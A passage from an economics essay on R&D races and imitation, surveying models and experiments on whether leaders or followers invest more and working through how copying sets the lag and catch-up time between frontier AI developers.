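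Research costs also matter, so the race may drift towards positions where the two firms together spend less. These costs also create feedback, because firms' efforts affect how the gap moves and the expected movement of the gap affects their efforts. In simulations, Budd and colleagues found that this feedback can produce equilibria in which the follower works harder even though every other effect favours the leader. So the profits at each gap may not be enough to predict which firm will gain ground.

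Hörner models a race that never ends and rejects the general claim that competition is fiercest when firms are closest. In this model, a firm invests when it is far enough ahead to secure a durable lead. It also invests when it is behind, to regain the lead and to stop its rival from increasing its own. A leader that spends heavily despite a wide gap may therefore be trying to make further challenges pointless, rather than responding to a close challenger.

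### When the follower works harder or the leader rests

A firm's past research can also give it a reason to ease off. In Doraszelski's model, each firm builds up a stock of knowledge, and its chance of success at any moment can depend on both that stock and its current effort, so it can still succeed after cutting its spending. Suppose the prize is worth 100, the leader's place in the race is worth 60 and the follower's 40. Winning now would gain the leader 40 and the follower 60, so the follower has more reason to pay for an immediate chance of success. Doraszelski cautions that this argument is only suggestive, because the values of the two places depend on how hard the firms work.

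Doraszelski solved the model numerically for several kinds of research. In the main examples, knowledge depreciates at 20 percent a year, the loser's payoff is a fifth of the winner's, and a race between two firms starting from nothing lasts three years on average. In three of the four examples where knowledge matters, the follower always spends more than the leader. The exception has increasing returns, meaning that each addition to a firm's knowledge raises its arrival rate by more than the last. In that case, a follower with little knowledge spends less than the leader at first, but spends more once the two firms' combined knowledge is large enough.

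The main difference from Harris and Vickers's 1987 model is what past research does for a firm. Past research encourages effort if it takes the firm to a later stage, where the next success is worth more, but it can substitute for effort if it keeps producing chances of the same success. AI research probably has both features, since a trained model is a completed step, while a research team's know-how is more like a stock.

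Doraszelski's real-world example is the race to sequence the human genome. After the company Celera Genomics announced its challenge in 1998, the Human Genome Project moved its target date from 2005 to 2003. Celera started as the underdog but completed a draft in 2000, and Doraszelski counts it as the winner. The example shows that a follower doesn't always give up, but not that only followers try harder, since the established project also sped up its work.

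A leader may also work hard at first and slow down later. In *Leadership Cycles*, Denicolò and Zanchettin (2010) modelled industries in which a new leader does much of the research and may innovate several times in a row. As its successes accumulate, it becomes less willing to invest, until it stops and a newcomer overtakes it. Someone who studied such an industry for only a few years could easily mistake one phase of this cycle for how leaders behave in general.

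In other cases, a leader can safely stop innovating for a while. In *Innovate to Lead or Innovate to Prevail*, Piazza and Zheng (2019) assume that the follower's research becomes more expensive as the gap grows. A follower one step behind can innovate as cheaply as the leader, but it gives up if it falls two steps behind. A leader that is one step ahead may therefore work hard for a second step and then stop, because the follower no longer threatens it. The two-step lead eventually shrinks to one step, for example as knowledge spreads, and the contest resumes.

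The share of time an industry spends in open contest depends on how quickly leaders gain the second step and how quickly two-step leads decay. If these rates are 0.5 and 0.1 a year, industries are in open contest only 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or one sixth, of the time. The leader's effort makes research more intense during the contest but also ends the contest sooner. Piazza and Zheng found that in their model the second effect always outweighs the first, so the economy grows more slowly than it would if only followers innovated.

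In Etro's model, leaders commit to their research in advance and face free entry, so they have less reason to slow their research. Contrary to the usual interpretation, Etro concludes that a long-lived leader can be a sign of open competition, and that constant turnover can be a sign of barriers to entry.

Free entry is a doubtful assumption for frontier AI. If only a few firms can afford to compete, Etro's result for a fixed number of challengers is more relevant. In that result, the same commitment makes the leader do less research.

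### Laboratory races

These theories are hard to test on real firms, which differ in many ways besides their position in a race. In a laboratory, experimenters can assign positions and profits. But the participants play for small sums, so the results are better evidence about how people respond to incentives than about how AI companies behave.

In *Racing with uncertainty*, Zizzo (2002) tested Harris and Vickers's 1987 model and found limited support for it. Leaders did not invest more than followers, except perhaps when the followers were far behind. The race also did not come to resemble a monopoly as the gap widened.

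More recent results fit the theory better. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) ran 470 races among 94 people, who faced a new randomly chosen opponent in each race. The first player to collect 16 knowledge points won a prize of 20. In each round, a player could buy one point for 0.2, two points for 0.8, or nothing, and both players received an extra point if both invested.

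In equilibrium, a follower who is two or more points behind gives up at once, and the leader continues to buy one point a round. When the players are level, both buy two. The participants bought about 1.7 points a round when level, 1.5 when ahead and 0.9 when behind. This ranking matches the theory, but followers invested more than it predicts. Part of the difference may come from rounds with a one-point gap, in which the equilibrium allows followers to invest. Persisting rarely won followers the race, since players who started two or four points ahead won about 95 percent of the time.

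These races had a finishing line. *Understanding perpetual R&D races* (Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo, 2010) studied races with uncertain progress, several prizes and no fixed end, which are closer to repeated races. In theory, small changes in the set-up determine whether competition continues or one player becomes an entrenched leader and total research falls. In the experiment, participants were much less sensitive to these changes, and most versions moved towards entrenched leadership. An earlier paper on the experiment, *A Test of Perpetual R&D Races* (2006), reports that this happened in three of the four versions and that participants invested too much on average.

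Participants also invested most when they were close together. In a 2008 version of the paper, Breitmoser and colleagues argue that this has little to do with rivalry. They can explain it with a model in which players usually choose better options but sometimes make mistakes. If they are right, intense effort in a close race is weak evidence that competitors have correctly calculated what the lead is worth. The experiment is also a reason not to rely on predictions about AI that depend on small differences in costs or profits.

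Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues (2014), in *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation*, tested the role of profits more directly. In each period, a leader received 200 points and a follower nothing. Level players received 100 each in one version, which kept their joint profit at 200, and nothing in another.

In an experiment with 86 people, players who were level invested more to get ahead when being level earned them no profit. In longer games, they raised their chosen chance of success by about 10 percentage points, or 35 percent. Followers invested less, since drawing level no longer brought any immediate profit. In a separate experiment with 118 people and 50 periods per game, players spent less time level when they earned less from being level. This fits Budd and colleagues' prediction that the gap between players tends to move toward where their joint payoffs are greater.

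### Evidence from industry

The disk-drive industry offers some evidence that followers gain ground. Lerner (1997), in *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, found that firms trailing the technological leader innovated more, controlling for technological opportunity, financing constraints and the turnover of firms. Lerner interprets this as support for Reinganum's account of incumbents and challengers.

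But a trailing firm may innovate more without working harder, because its next improvement can be easier once the leader has shown what is possible. Lerner's result is therefore better evidence about which firm gains ground than about which works harder.

Piazza and Zheng studied research spending using the accounts of US companies from 1962 to 2018. They defined an industry's leader as the firm with the largest market share. On average, leaders accounted for 20 percent of their industry's sales and 23 percent of its research spending, so they spent only slightly more than their size would suggest.

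Piazza and Zheng followed firms that led at some point in the ten most research-intensive industries, and compared each firm's research spending with its market share over time. They found that spending rises with market share and then falls, forming an inverted U. By their estimates, a firm whose share grows from 20 to 40 percent roughly triples its research spending. Spending peaks at a share of about 66 percent, and by 80 percent it is about 15 percent below the peak. Spending follows a similar curve with the length of time a firm has led, peaking at about 21 years.

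This fits the idea that leaders work to get away from their rivals and then relax, but it is not strong evidence, because market share is a rough proxy for a technological gap and higher research spending may itself raise a firm's share. The curves also describe only the leader, so a leader whose spending is past its peak could still be spending more than its closest follower.

The table below shows which firm tends to gain ground under each of the main conditions, not counting any ground the follower gains by copying.

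| Condition | Who tends to gain ground | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Firms earn less in total when level than when apart | Leader | Gilbert and Newbery; Budd and colleagues |
| Firms earn more in total when level than when apart | Follower | Budd and colleagues |
| The next advance is drastic and its timing is uncertain | Follower | Reinganum |
| Two firms cannot both profit, and the follower can never become the favourite | Leader, immediately | Fudenberg and colleagues |
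| The follower can jump ahead at a new stage or speed up unseen | Either firm while they are close, the leader once the gap is wide | Fudenberg and colleagues |
| Progress is uncertain and the race has a finishing line | Leader | Harris and Vickers |
| The race is endless and a wide gap secures a durable lead | Leader once it is well ahead; before that, the follower fights back | Hörner |
| Past research keeps adding to a firm's chances, without increasing returns | Follower | Doraszelski |
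| Repeated success makes the leader less willing to invest | Leader at first, then a newcomer | Denicolò and Zanchettin |
| The follower's research costs rise with the gap | Leader, until its lead decays | Piazza and Zheng |
| Entry is free and the leader commits to its research first | Leader | Etro |

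## When a lead survives copying: the arithmetic of the gap

A follower that does less research than the leader can still keep up by copying. The easiest way to see whether copying can also put it ahead is to track the gap between leader and follower while holding each side's effort fixed. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* does this for the AI programmes of two rival countries, and the same arithmetic works for two firms.

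### Where the gap settles

Suppose the leader advances by *v* points a month on some capability scale. The follower's own research adds *a* points a month, and copying closes a share *δ* of the remaining gap *G* each month. The gap therefore changes at a monthly rate of

*v* − *a* − *δG*.

When the gap is small, the follower has little to copy and the leader pulls away. When the gap is wide, copying is fast and the gap shrinks. It settles where these forces balance, at the resting gap

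*G*\* = (*v* − *a*)/*δ*.

If *v* is 1, *a* is 0.5 and *δ* is 0.1, the gap settles at 5 points. At that gap, copying adds half a point a month to the follower's own research, which is enough to match the leader's pace. The calendar lag, the time since the leader passed the follower's current level, is five months.

The starting gap makes no difference in the long run. Gan's solution for the gap at time *t*, starting from *G*₀, is *G*\* + (*G*₀ − *G*\*)e^(−*δt*), so any departure from the resting gap halves every ln 2/*δ* months, or 6.9 months here. If a breakthrough lifts the leader by 10 points and widens the gap from 5 to 15, half of the extra 10 points is gone after 6.9 months, and about 1 point remains after 23. Only a lasting increase in the leader's research speed widens the gap permanently.

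The catch-up formula given earlier follows from the same equation. If the leader halts, the gap shrinks by *a* + *δG* a month. After *t* months it is (*G*₀ + *a*/*δ*)e^(−*δt*) − *a*/*δ*, which reaches zero after

ln(1 + *δG*₀/*a*)/*δ* months.

From a gap of 5 points, this comes to 10 × ln 2, or 6.9 months, compared with a lag of five months. A follower with no research of its own would keep halving the gap but never fully close it.

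Doubling *δ* to 0.2 halves all three measures, to a gap of 2.5 points, a lag of 2.5 months and a catch-up time of about 3.5 months. As *δ* grows without limit, they all shrink to zero, as in Gan's case of labs that publish everything immediately.

### Why speed adds so little to the lag

Dividing the resting gap by the leader's speed gives the steady calendar lag:

(1 − *a*/*v*)/*δ*.

This never exceeds 1/*δ*, which is ten months in the example, however fast the leader moves. The table below varies only the leader's speed, with *a* fixed at 0.5 and *δ* at 0.1.

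| Leader's speed, points a month | Resting gap, points | Calendar lag, months | Catch-up time, months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5.0 | 6.9 |
| 2 | 15 | 7.5 | 13.9 |
| 4 | 35 | 8.8 | 20.8 |
| 10 | 95 | 9.5 | 30.0 |

A tenfold increase in speed makes the gap 19 times as wide but less than doubles the lag. The lag has a ceiling of 1/*δ* because that is the average copying delay. If the follower closes a tenth of the gap each month, each point of the leader's progress in effect has a one-in-ten chance of reaching the follower each month, so it takes ten months on average. A faster leader gives its follower more points to copy but doesn't change how long each one takes.

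Catch-up time has no such ceiling. Once the gap has settled, catch-up time equals ln(*v*/*a*)/*δ*, so each doubling of the leader's speed adds 6.9 months. If two leaders with nearly the same lag have to stop, one can therefore keep its lead much longer than the other.

In the worked example of a repeated race above, the leader earned money from its lead only until the rival had a copy. If copying follows Gan's rule, a leader can do little to lengthen that period by working faster, though it may earn more from a wider gap. To stay ahead for longer, it has to slow copying, for instance through better security.

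### What overtaking requires

If the leader's speed, *v*, is greater than the speed of the follower's own research, *a*, the gap settles above zero and the follower never catches up. If the two speeds are equal, the gap shrinks towards zero without reaching it. The follower overtakes only if *v* is less than *a* and both speeds hold for long enough.

Suppose the leader in the example slows to 0.25 points a month when it is 5 points ahead. The follower passes it after 11 months. Without copying, the follower would close the gap by 0.25 points a month and take 20 months to catch up. Copying speeds up the overtaking, but the follower can overtake only because its own research is faster. The leader could still win if the contest had a final milestone and the leader reached it within 11 months.

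In the model, copying alone shrinks a lead but never reverses it, because a follower that has caught up has nothing left to copy. To get ahead, the follower has to do faster research of its own.

Slowing down can shrink a leader's lead even if the leader never falls behind. At 0.6 points a month, the leader in the example stays ahead indefinitely, but its lead settles at 1 point and its catch-up time falls from 6.9 months to 1.8.

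Gan's model has two simplifications that matter here. One is that copying runs in one direction, so a leader that falls behind does not copy the new leader. If both sides could copy at the same rate, the faster researcher would eventually lead by the difference in their research speeds divided by *δ*, whichever started in front.

The other is that research progresses smoothly, whereas breakthroughs come irregularly. Suppose a follower that is 5 points behind makes a breakthrough worth 8 points and takes the lead by 3. If both sides can copy and otherwise continue at their old speeds, the former leader is back in front after 4.7 months. Copying did not reverse the lead in this case either, but it kept the follower close enough for the breakthrough to do so. With *δ* at 0.2, any breakthrough of more than 2.5 points would have been enough. Fast copying should therefore make the lead change hands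 more often when breakthroughs are irregular, though the faster researcher still leads most of the time.

### Copying after a fixed delay

Gan's copying rule goes back to *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth* (Nelson and Phelps, 1966), which proposed two rules to explain why better-educated farmers and managers adopt new techniques sooner. Under the first, the technology in use is always a fixed number of years behind the best available, and education shortens the delay. Under the second, users close a share of the gap each year, and education raises that share. Nelson and Phelps thought the fixed delay less realistic, partly because people should adopt new techniques sooner when they have more to gain from them.

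If a follower copies with a fixed delay of five months and does no research of its own, it is always where the leader was five months ago. If the leader moves at 1 point a month, the gap is 5 points and the lag is five months, as in the earlier example. If the leader doubles its speed, the gap doubles but the lag stays the same. If the leader halts, the follower catches up in five months by copying alone, whereas under Gan's rule a follower with no research of its own would never catch up. A fixed delay therefore removes much of a halted leader's protection, but a follower that only copies still cannot pass it.

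A fixed delay also lets a leader gain more from a sudden burst of speed. For the first five months, the follower is still copying the leader's slower progress from before the burst, so all the extra progress widens the gap. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* has a related result: the longer an AI firm's internal capabilities stay hidden, the larger the lead it can build before its rival responds.

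Real copying probably has both features. A rival needs some minimum time to reproduce a new method, and after that it may learn faster the further behind it is. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, found that a developer 10 points further behind the leader in some category of tasks tended to improve by 4.8 points more with its next releases. This is consistent with progress rising with the gap, but it is not an estimate of *δ*, because it measures improvement per release rather than per month and combines gains from copying with gains from a developer's own research.

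### When the follower is too far behind to copy

Gan's rule implies that copying is fastest when the follower is furthest behind. That may be wrong for a developer that lacks the computing power or expertise to use the leader's methods. Benhabib and Spiegel (2002), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, studied this possibility for countries by comparing Nelson and Phelps's second rule with a "logistic" one, in which copying becomes less effective as the distance to the leader grows.

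Suppose the leader's technology improves by 8 percent a year, the follower's own research adds 2 percent, and the copying coefficient is 5 percent. Under Nelson and Phelps's rule, the follower falls behind until copying supplies the missing 6 percent a year, which happens when its technology is at about 45 percent of the leader's level. From then on, both grow at 8 percent. Under the logistic rule, copying can never add more than 5 percent, so the follower grows by at most 7 percent a year and its calendar lag increases without limit.

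Benhabib and Spiegel fitted both rules to the productivity growth of 84 countries between 1960 and 1995, and the logistic one fitted better. Their estimates implied that 27 countries had too little schooling in 1960 to keep pace with the United States, and 22 of these did grow more slowly than it. This match is weaker evidence than it seems, because they estimated the schooling threshold from the same data. Countries are also only a rough guide to AI developers, which can hire each other's staff and buy the same chips. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that copying will keep every follower within a fixed distance of the leader.

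### Copying that lets a follower jump ahead

The main lesson is weaker if a follower can copy everything at once. In *Innovation and imitation* (2020), a firm that fails to innovate can pay to jump straight to the highest productivity level in its industry. The paper calls this leapfrogging, although the firm only draws level. It still needs its own innovation to get ahead, but it has as good a chance as the leader of making the next one. The follower therefore no longer needs faster research to take the lead, only equal research and some luck, as in the repeated race above, where each copy restored equality.

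Copying can reverse a lead in one step if the follower can gain more than the whole gap. The physicists ben-Avraham, Majumdar and Redner studied a contest of this kind in *A Toy Model of the Rat Race*. In the version with two competitors, one of them, chosen at random, moves at each step. The leader advances by a random amount between zero and the current gap. The follower advances by a random amount between zero and *m* times the gap, where *m* is a "catch-up factor".

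If *m* is below 1, the leader stays ahead forever. If *m* is above 1, each of the follower's moves has a 1 − 1/*m* chance of taking the lead, which is one in three when *m* is 1.5 and three in four when *m* is 4. In a typical run, the leader pulls further and further ahead if *m* is below about 0.6. If *m* is above about 3.4, the lead changes hands many times and the gap tends to grow, because each overtaking can open a wider gap than the last. Between these values, the gap shrinks to zero and both competitors stop advancing.

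They stop because every step in the model is proportional to the gap, so nobody can progress once it closes. AI developers also do research that does not depend on how far apart they are, so this part of the result probably has no counterpart in AI. The condition for overtaking is more useful. The follower has to turn the leader's advance into a larger one of its own, which might happen if it applied a published method with more computing power or avoided the leader's mistakes.

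Whether this counts as copying depends partly on the definition. To pass the leader, the follower needs something the leader does not have, and Gan's model would treat that as the follower's own research. Gan's rule assumes that this research does not depend on what the follower has copied. If learning from the leader also makes the follower a better researcher, *a* rises with copying, and copying can contribute indirectly to a reversal.

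### Gan's calibration and its limits

Gan's main scenario uses a fuller version of the model, in which research speeds up as capability and computing power grow. The scenario matches the six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time described earlier only if copying closes 10.6 percent of the gap each month and initially supplies about 81 percent of the follower's progress.

The two times are judgements, not measurements. They come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which puts the American lead over China at "about 4-8 months" and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted.

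The ratio of catch-up time to the lag determines the share of progress that comes from copying. In the constant-speed model, this ratio equals (1 + *u*) ln(1 + *u*)/*u*, where *u* is copying divided by own research at the moment of the halt. If catch-up takes 12 months and the lag is six months, the ratio is 2, so *u* is about 3.9 and copying supplies 80 percent of progress at the halt.

The estimated share of the follower's progress that comes from copying is sensitive to the lag. With the same 12-month catch-up time, Gan finds that this share is 94 percent if the lag is four months and 58 percent if it is eight. The corresponding values of *δ* are about 24 and 7 percent a month. The AI Futures Project's range of lags therefore fits both a follower that copies nearly everything and one that does over 40 percent of the work itself, even before allowing for error in the catch-up time.

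The follower's own research determines whether it can overtake the leader. In Gan's main scenario, that research runs at only 13 percent of the leader's full-speed pace at the same capability and date. The leader normally puts half of its computing power into capability research, and the pace of research rises with the square root of the computing power used for it. The leader could therefore cut that share to about 0.86 percent and still stay ahead, but its lead would eventually be tiny, leaving it almost no time to react to the follower.

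Gan also considers followers that copy less and do more of their own research, with the lag still set at six months. If copying supplies 41 percent of the follower's initial progress, catch-up takes 7.6 months instead of 12. If the follower keeps pace entirely through its own research, catch-up takes 6 months, or 4.4 months if it also has as much computing power as the leader. A six-month lead gives the leader much less time over a follower that is strong at research than over one that relies on copying, which matters for any agreement to pause.

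The leader can gain time by slowing either the follower's copying or the follower's own research. In the main scenario, halving the copying rate lengthens catch-up from 12 months to 14.9, and cutting the follower's research speed by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5. These figures start from today's gap, so they leave out the time gained later as slower copying widens the gap. In the simple example with a resting gap of 5 points, reducing *δ* by a tenth adds 0.2 months to the catch-up time at first, and nearly 0.8 months once the gap has widened to its new resting level. A leader that improves its security shortly before it has to stop will therefore gain much less time than one that did so a year or two earlier.

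## How copying changes the incentive to innovate

The calculation of the gap assumed that each firm's effort was fixed, but a firm that expects rivals to copy it will probably choose a different effort. It has less reason to pay for research if its lead will end sooner. But copying also brings firms level more often, and level firms may have the most to gain from the next advance. Copying can therefore slow progress or speed it up, depending on which effect is larger.

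### Drawing level before leading

Aghion, Harris and colleagues (2001) studied the two effects together in *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation*. In their model, two firms share an industry, and the follower must draw level with the leader before it can compete for the lead. However far behind it is, the follower needs only one success to draw level, either through its own research or by copying. Copying happens at a rate *h*. If *h* is 0.5 a year, a follower that does no research will have a working copy after two years on average.

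Two level firms compete harder on price than a leader and a follower do, so they earn less in total. Each therefore has a strong reason to get ahead, which the authors call the motive to escape competition.

The 2000 version of the paper solves the simplest case by assuming that a firm can never be more than one step ahead, so a leader does no research. This approximates an industry in which each advance is so large that a second one would add little to the leader's profit.

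### A worked example

Suppose a leader earns 0.5 per unit of time, and followers and level firms earn nothing. An arrival rate of *n* costs *n*²/2 per unit of time, as in the earlier example with a fixed copying delay, and discounting is close to zero. Let *n*₀ be the effort of each level firm and *n*₁ the effort of a follower.

As before, a firm's effort equals its gain from success, so *n*₀ also measures how much more a leader's position is worth than a level firm's, and *n*₁ measures how much more a level firm's position is worth than a follower's. The expected return per unit of time, counting both income and changes of position, is

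- 0.5 − (*n*₁ + *h*)*n*₀ for a leader,
- *n*₀²/2 − *n*₀*n*₁ for a level firm,
- *n*₁²/2 + *hn*₁ for a follower.

When discounting is close to zero, these three returns must be equal. Equating the first two gives *n*₀²/2 + *hn*₀ = 0.5, and therefore

*n*₀ = −*h* + √(*h*² + 1).

Equating the last two gives

*n*₁ = −(*h* + *n*₀) + √(*h*² + *n*₀² + 1).

The frontier, meaning the best technology in the industry, advances only when a level firm succeeds. The firms stay level for 1/(2*n*₀) units of time on average, and the lead that follows lasts 1/(*n*₁ + *h*). Each such cycle moves the frontier by one step, so its pace is

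2*n*₀(*n*₁ + *h*)/(2*n*₀ + *n*₁ + *h*).

| Copying rate, *h* | Level firm's effort, *n*₀ | Follower's effort, *n*₁ | Average length of a lead | Share of time level | Pace of the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 2.4 | 17% | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.16 | 1.5 | 35% | 0.43 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.06 | 0.9 | 56% | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 81% | 0.38 |

Faster copying reduces everyone's effort, but the frontier speeds up until *h* is just under 1. Without copying, the industry spends 83 percent of its time waiting for a follower to repeat what the leader has already done, and copying shortens this wait. At *h* = 1, total research spending is 60 percent lower than at *h* = 0, and the frontier moves 35 percent faster.

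Beyond that point, the firms are level most of the time but have little reason to get ahead. If copying were instant, they would do no research.

The average lead gets shorter throughout, from 2.4 units of time to 0.5, so short leads don't show that copying is holding back progress. The copying rate at which the frontier moves fastest also depends on how much a lead is worth. If a leader earned four times as much, that rate would double, and so would every effort in the table.

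Some copying can raise both firms' profits. Averaged over time, each firm's profit after research costs is 0.086 with no copying, 0.092 when *h* is 0.5 and 0.061 when *h* is 1. Two firms that could agree in advance would accept a little copying because it would save them research costs. But a firm that has just taken the lead would rather not be copied, so the agreement would be hard to keep.

### How general the result is

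In the full model, leads can be of any size and leaders keep doing research. Aghion and colleagues solved it numerically, using values that roughly match American growth and research spending since the Second World War. They found that a little copying almost always raises growth and too much always lowers it, so the relationship between copying and growth is an inverted U. When each advance is very small, a leader does about as much research as a firm level with its rival, but the frontier moves twice as fast when firms are level because two firms are advancing it instead of one.

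Any copying lowers growth if the two firms' products are almost perfect substitutes and advances are not very large. This exception may apply to AI, since Arbel and Tokson suggest that AI customers may switch easily. The worked example also implies near-perfect substitutes, because firms that are level earn nothing. Copying still raises growth at first in that example because advances are so large that a leader stops work. Leading AI developers do not stop, so the example probably overstates how much copying speeds up AI progress.

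The model also leaves out entry by new firms and has only two competitors. With five developers, two or three may be nearly level even when nobody can copy the leader, in which case copying would add less to the incentive to innovate.

The main version of the model assumes that a follower can copy a large lead as easily as a small one. Aghion and colleagues also tried a version in which catching up becomes harder as the gap grows. Followers then did less research, while leaders and firms level with their rivals did more, because each further step made a lead safer.

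### Protecting large leads more than small ones

Acemoglu and Akcigit (2012), in *Intellectual Property Rights Policy, Competition and Innovation*, found that making the largest leads the hardest to copy works better than making them the easiest. Aghion and colleagues had suggested making them the easiest in 2001, which might seem sensible if firms do most research when they are level.

A leader's incentive to take another step depends on how much more a larger lead is worth than its present one. Suppose a one-step lead is worth 60 and a two-step lead 80, so the second step is worth 20. If the law makes only one-step leads easier to copy, the value of a one-step lead might fall to 50 while a two-step lead stays close to 80. The leader would then gain almost 30 by taking the second step. If the law instead weakens protection for both, their values might fall to 50 and 62, and the gain would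 be only 12.

In the main version of Acemoglu and Akcigit's model, full patent protection gives growth of 1.86 percent a year. Under the best policy they found, protection lasts on average about a year and a half for a firm one step ahead and about twelve years for a firm two steps ahead, and it never ends for firms further ahead. Growth rises to 2.04 percent, and fewer people work in research. The security of a large lead also encourages firms with small leads, which they call a trickle-down effect.

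In Acemoglu and Akcigit's model, weakening protection equally for all leaders lowered growth. This result probably conflicts with the inverted U less than it appears to, because they assume that the two firms' products are perfect substitutes and that each advance improves the technology by only 5 percent. These conditions resemble the exception that Aghion and colleagues found.

Technical difficulty might make copying slower when an AI developer's lead is larger, even though no authority sets the copying rate that way. If rivals can easily reproduce small improvements but lack the computing power or expertise to reproduce large ones, a leader has an extra reason to extend its lead. Under Gan's copying rule, a larger lead gives no such protection, because the follower closes a fixed share of the gap each month.

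### When a copier helps the firm it copies

A firm that copies an invention may also improve on it, and the original inventor can then build on the improvement. *Sequential innovation, patents, and imitation* (Bessen and Maskin, 2009) studied industries in which each invention builds on the last and firms try different lines of research, so an invention is more likely with two firms than with one.

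For example, suppose an invention is worth 100, research is free, and one firm has a 50 percent chance of finding the invention, while two firms have a 75 percent chance between them. If there is only one invention to find, a firm working alone expects 50. With a rival, each firm gets half the value whichever of them succeeds, because the other copies it, so each expects 37.5, less than it would expect alone.

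Now suppose that every success opens the way to another invention with the same value and the same odds, and that a failure ends the sequence. One firm alone can expect one success, worth 100. Two firms can expect three successes, and each firm gets half the total value, or 150. Each firm is better off with a rival that copies it, because the sequence lasts longer.

The result depends on how much the firms lose by competing. If each firm kept less than a third of an invention's value instead of half, it would be better off alone. The firms' research also has to differ enough. If a second firm raised the chance of success only to 60 percent, the two firms could expect 1.5 successes, worth 75 to each, which is less than the 100 one firm would get alone.

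Bessen and Maskin find support for their argument in the American software industry. Courts strengthened patent protection for software in the 1980s and 1990s, and the firms that obtained most of the new patents then reduced their research spending relative to sales. This is hard to explain if patents mainly encourage research. But many other things changed in the industry during those years, so the evidence about copying is only suggestive.

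AI research is clearly sequential, but it is less clear how much developers' lines of research differ. If they all scale up similar methods, a second developer adds less to the chance of success. One developer's failure is also unlikely to end the sequence of advances, though it might delay the next one. The benefit of being copied is therefore likely to be smaller for AI developers than in the example.

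Copying can also reduce the variety of ideas available to an industry. Denrell and Fang, in *Competition, Shifting Leadership, and Industry Progress*, simulated 100 firms, each choosing one of ten options for each of 100 practices. Each practice has one right option, and a firm's performance is the number it gets right. At the start, the average firm gets 10 right and the best about 18. In each period, every firm copies the best performer on about five practices, without knowing which of the leader's choices are right.

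If one firm starts with 30 right answers, the industry eventually does worse than if its best firm starts with 20. All the others copy the same leader, including its mistakes, for many periods, and good practices found only in a few weak firms can disappear. When firms start closer together, the lead changes hands and copiers learn from several leaders. Adding a second strong firm, with 28 right answers, removed the disadvantage.

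The disadvantage also disappeared when firms copied about 30 practices per period instead of five, because they caught up before the leader's mistakes could spread far. Firms in this simulation do no research, so they cannot recover a lost idea, whereas AI developers can rediscover a neglected method. The simulation therefore supports the claim that it matters whom firms copy more strongly than the claim that a dominant AI developer would hold back progress.

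### Sharing every finding at once

The step-by-step model implies that research stops if copying is instant. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan finds that instant copying only slows research to the pace the labs would choose jointly. Gan's labs still gain from research because they all profit when the technology reaches a final milestone, and they profit more if it gets there sooner.

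When three labs race in secret, each has two reasons to go faster than the three would choose together. Arriving earlier improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize at its rivals' expense. It also adds to the risk of a catastrophe that would ruin all three, but each lab counts only its own third of that loss.

Publishing everything removes both reasons. Extra research by one lab moves all three forward together, so it doesn't improve that lab's chance of winning the prize. It also brings forward every lab's gains and raises the shared risk in the same proportion. Each lab therefore weighs the whole added risk against the benefit of earlier arrival, as the three would if they decided together.

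Ending the contest for the prize would not be enough on its own. Gan's illustrative scenario assumes that labs put 50 percent of their computing power into capability research while racing. They would cut this to 0.33 percent if speed no longer affected the prize, and to 0.06 percent with full sharing. The size of these cuts depends on the scenario's assumption of a very high risk of catastrophe, so they are a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its likely scale.

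Real publication would fall short of Gan's ideal. A lab that publishes after a delay keeps its head start until then, so labs would still have some reason to race. Labs may also keep some research private, and findings published for domestic labs would reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out. Partial openness might therefore do little to slow the race, and could speed up developers that would otherwise be far behind.

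Gan also assumes that contributing to shared research affects a lab only through timing and risk. In practice, a lab would also give up computing power that it could use to serve customers. Its rivals would share the progress but not this loss, so labs might go even more slowly than they would jointly choose. That joint choice reflects only the labs' interests, not what customers lose by waiting or what everyone else would lose in a catastrophe.

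### Secrecy and delayed release

A leader can lower the copying rate by keeping its secrets better. If both firms in the worked example did this, so that *h* fell from 1 to 0.5, the average lead would lengthen from 0.9 to 1.5 units of time. Level firms would also work about 50 percent harder, because winning would be worth more. The frontier would still slow slightly, from 0.46 to 0.43, because the firms would spend less time level.

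Secrecy has its own drawbacks. *Little patents and big secrets* (Anton and Yao, 2004) starts from the fact that an innovator often has to reveal something, for instance to obtain a patent or to persuade other firms to invest in complementary products. The disclosure helps rivals imitate the advance and infer how large it is. As the title suggests, firms have more reason to keep a large advance secret than a small one. An AI developer faces a similar problem when it wants to impress customers and investors without showing rivals which line of research to follow.

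Firms can also make their products harder to take apart. The economist Emeric Henry modelled a contest in which an innovator invests in this protection and imitators invest in getting around it. The most profitable protection was generally expensive and did not protect well. So a leader's spending on secrecy may be worthwhile even if its secrets leak.

A leader can also hold back a finished technology. Aghion and colleagues considered this in an extension of their model, where a follower learns by examining the leader's product and can copy only what the leader has put to use. Suppose a leader is two steps ahead but sells only the first step. If the follower copies it, the leader can release the second step at once. Until then, the leader gives up the extra profit the better product would have earned.

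They found that leaders sometimes hold back an innovation in this way, but only when they are more than one step ahead of the follower.

Holding back a release becomes risky if a rival might release first. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) models AI releases as a preemption game, in which each firm gains by moving before its rival. In the game's equilibrium, two firms never release in the same month, and the lead alternates between them. If releases are cheap, they come one or two months apart, and the lead changes eight to twelve times a year. If releases cost several times as much, they come five or six months apart, and the lead changes two or three times a year.

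The same paper counts 30 frontier releases, eight of them by Anthropic. The median Anthropic release came a week after a rival's. This fits the idea that a leader times its releases to respond to competitors, although some short gaps would occur by chance when several firms release models often.

### Restricting or selling access

A leader could also let a rival use its technology for a fee, but the two may not agree on the fee. Suppose a leader's position is worth 100 and a follower's 20, and each would be worth 50 if they were level. The leader would want at least 50 to give up its lead, but the follower would pay at most 30. Acemoglu and Akcigit found this problem at every gap they examined, so voluntary licensing did not occur in their model. The cause is again the efficiency effect, since two level firms earn less in total than a leader and a follower.

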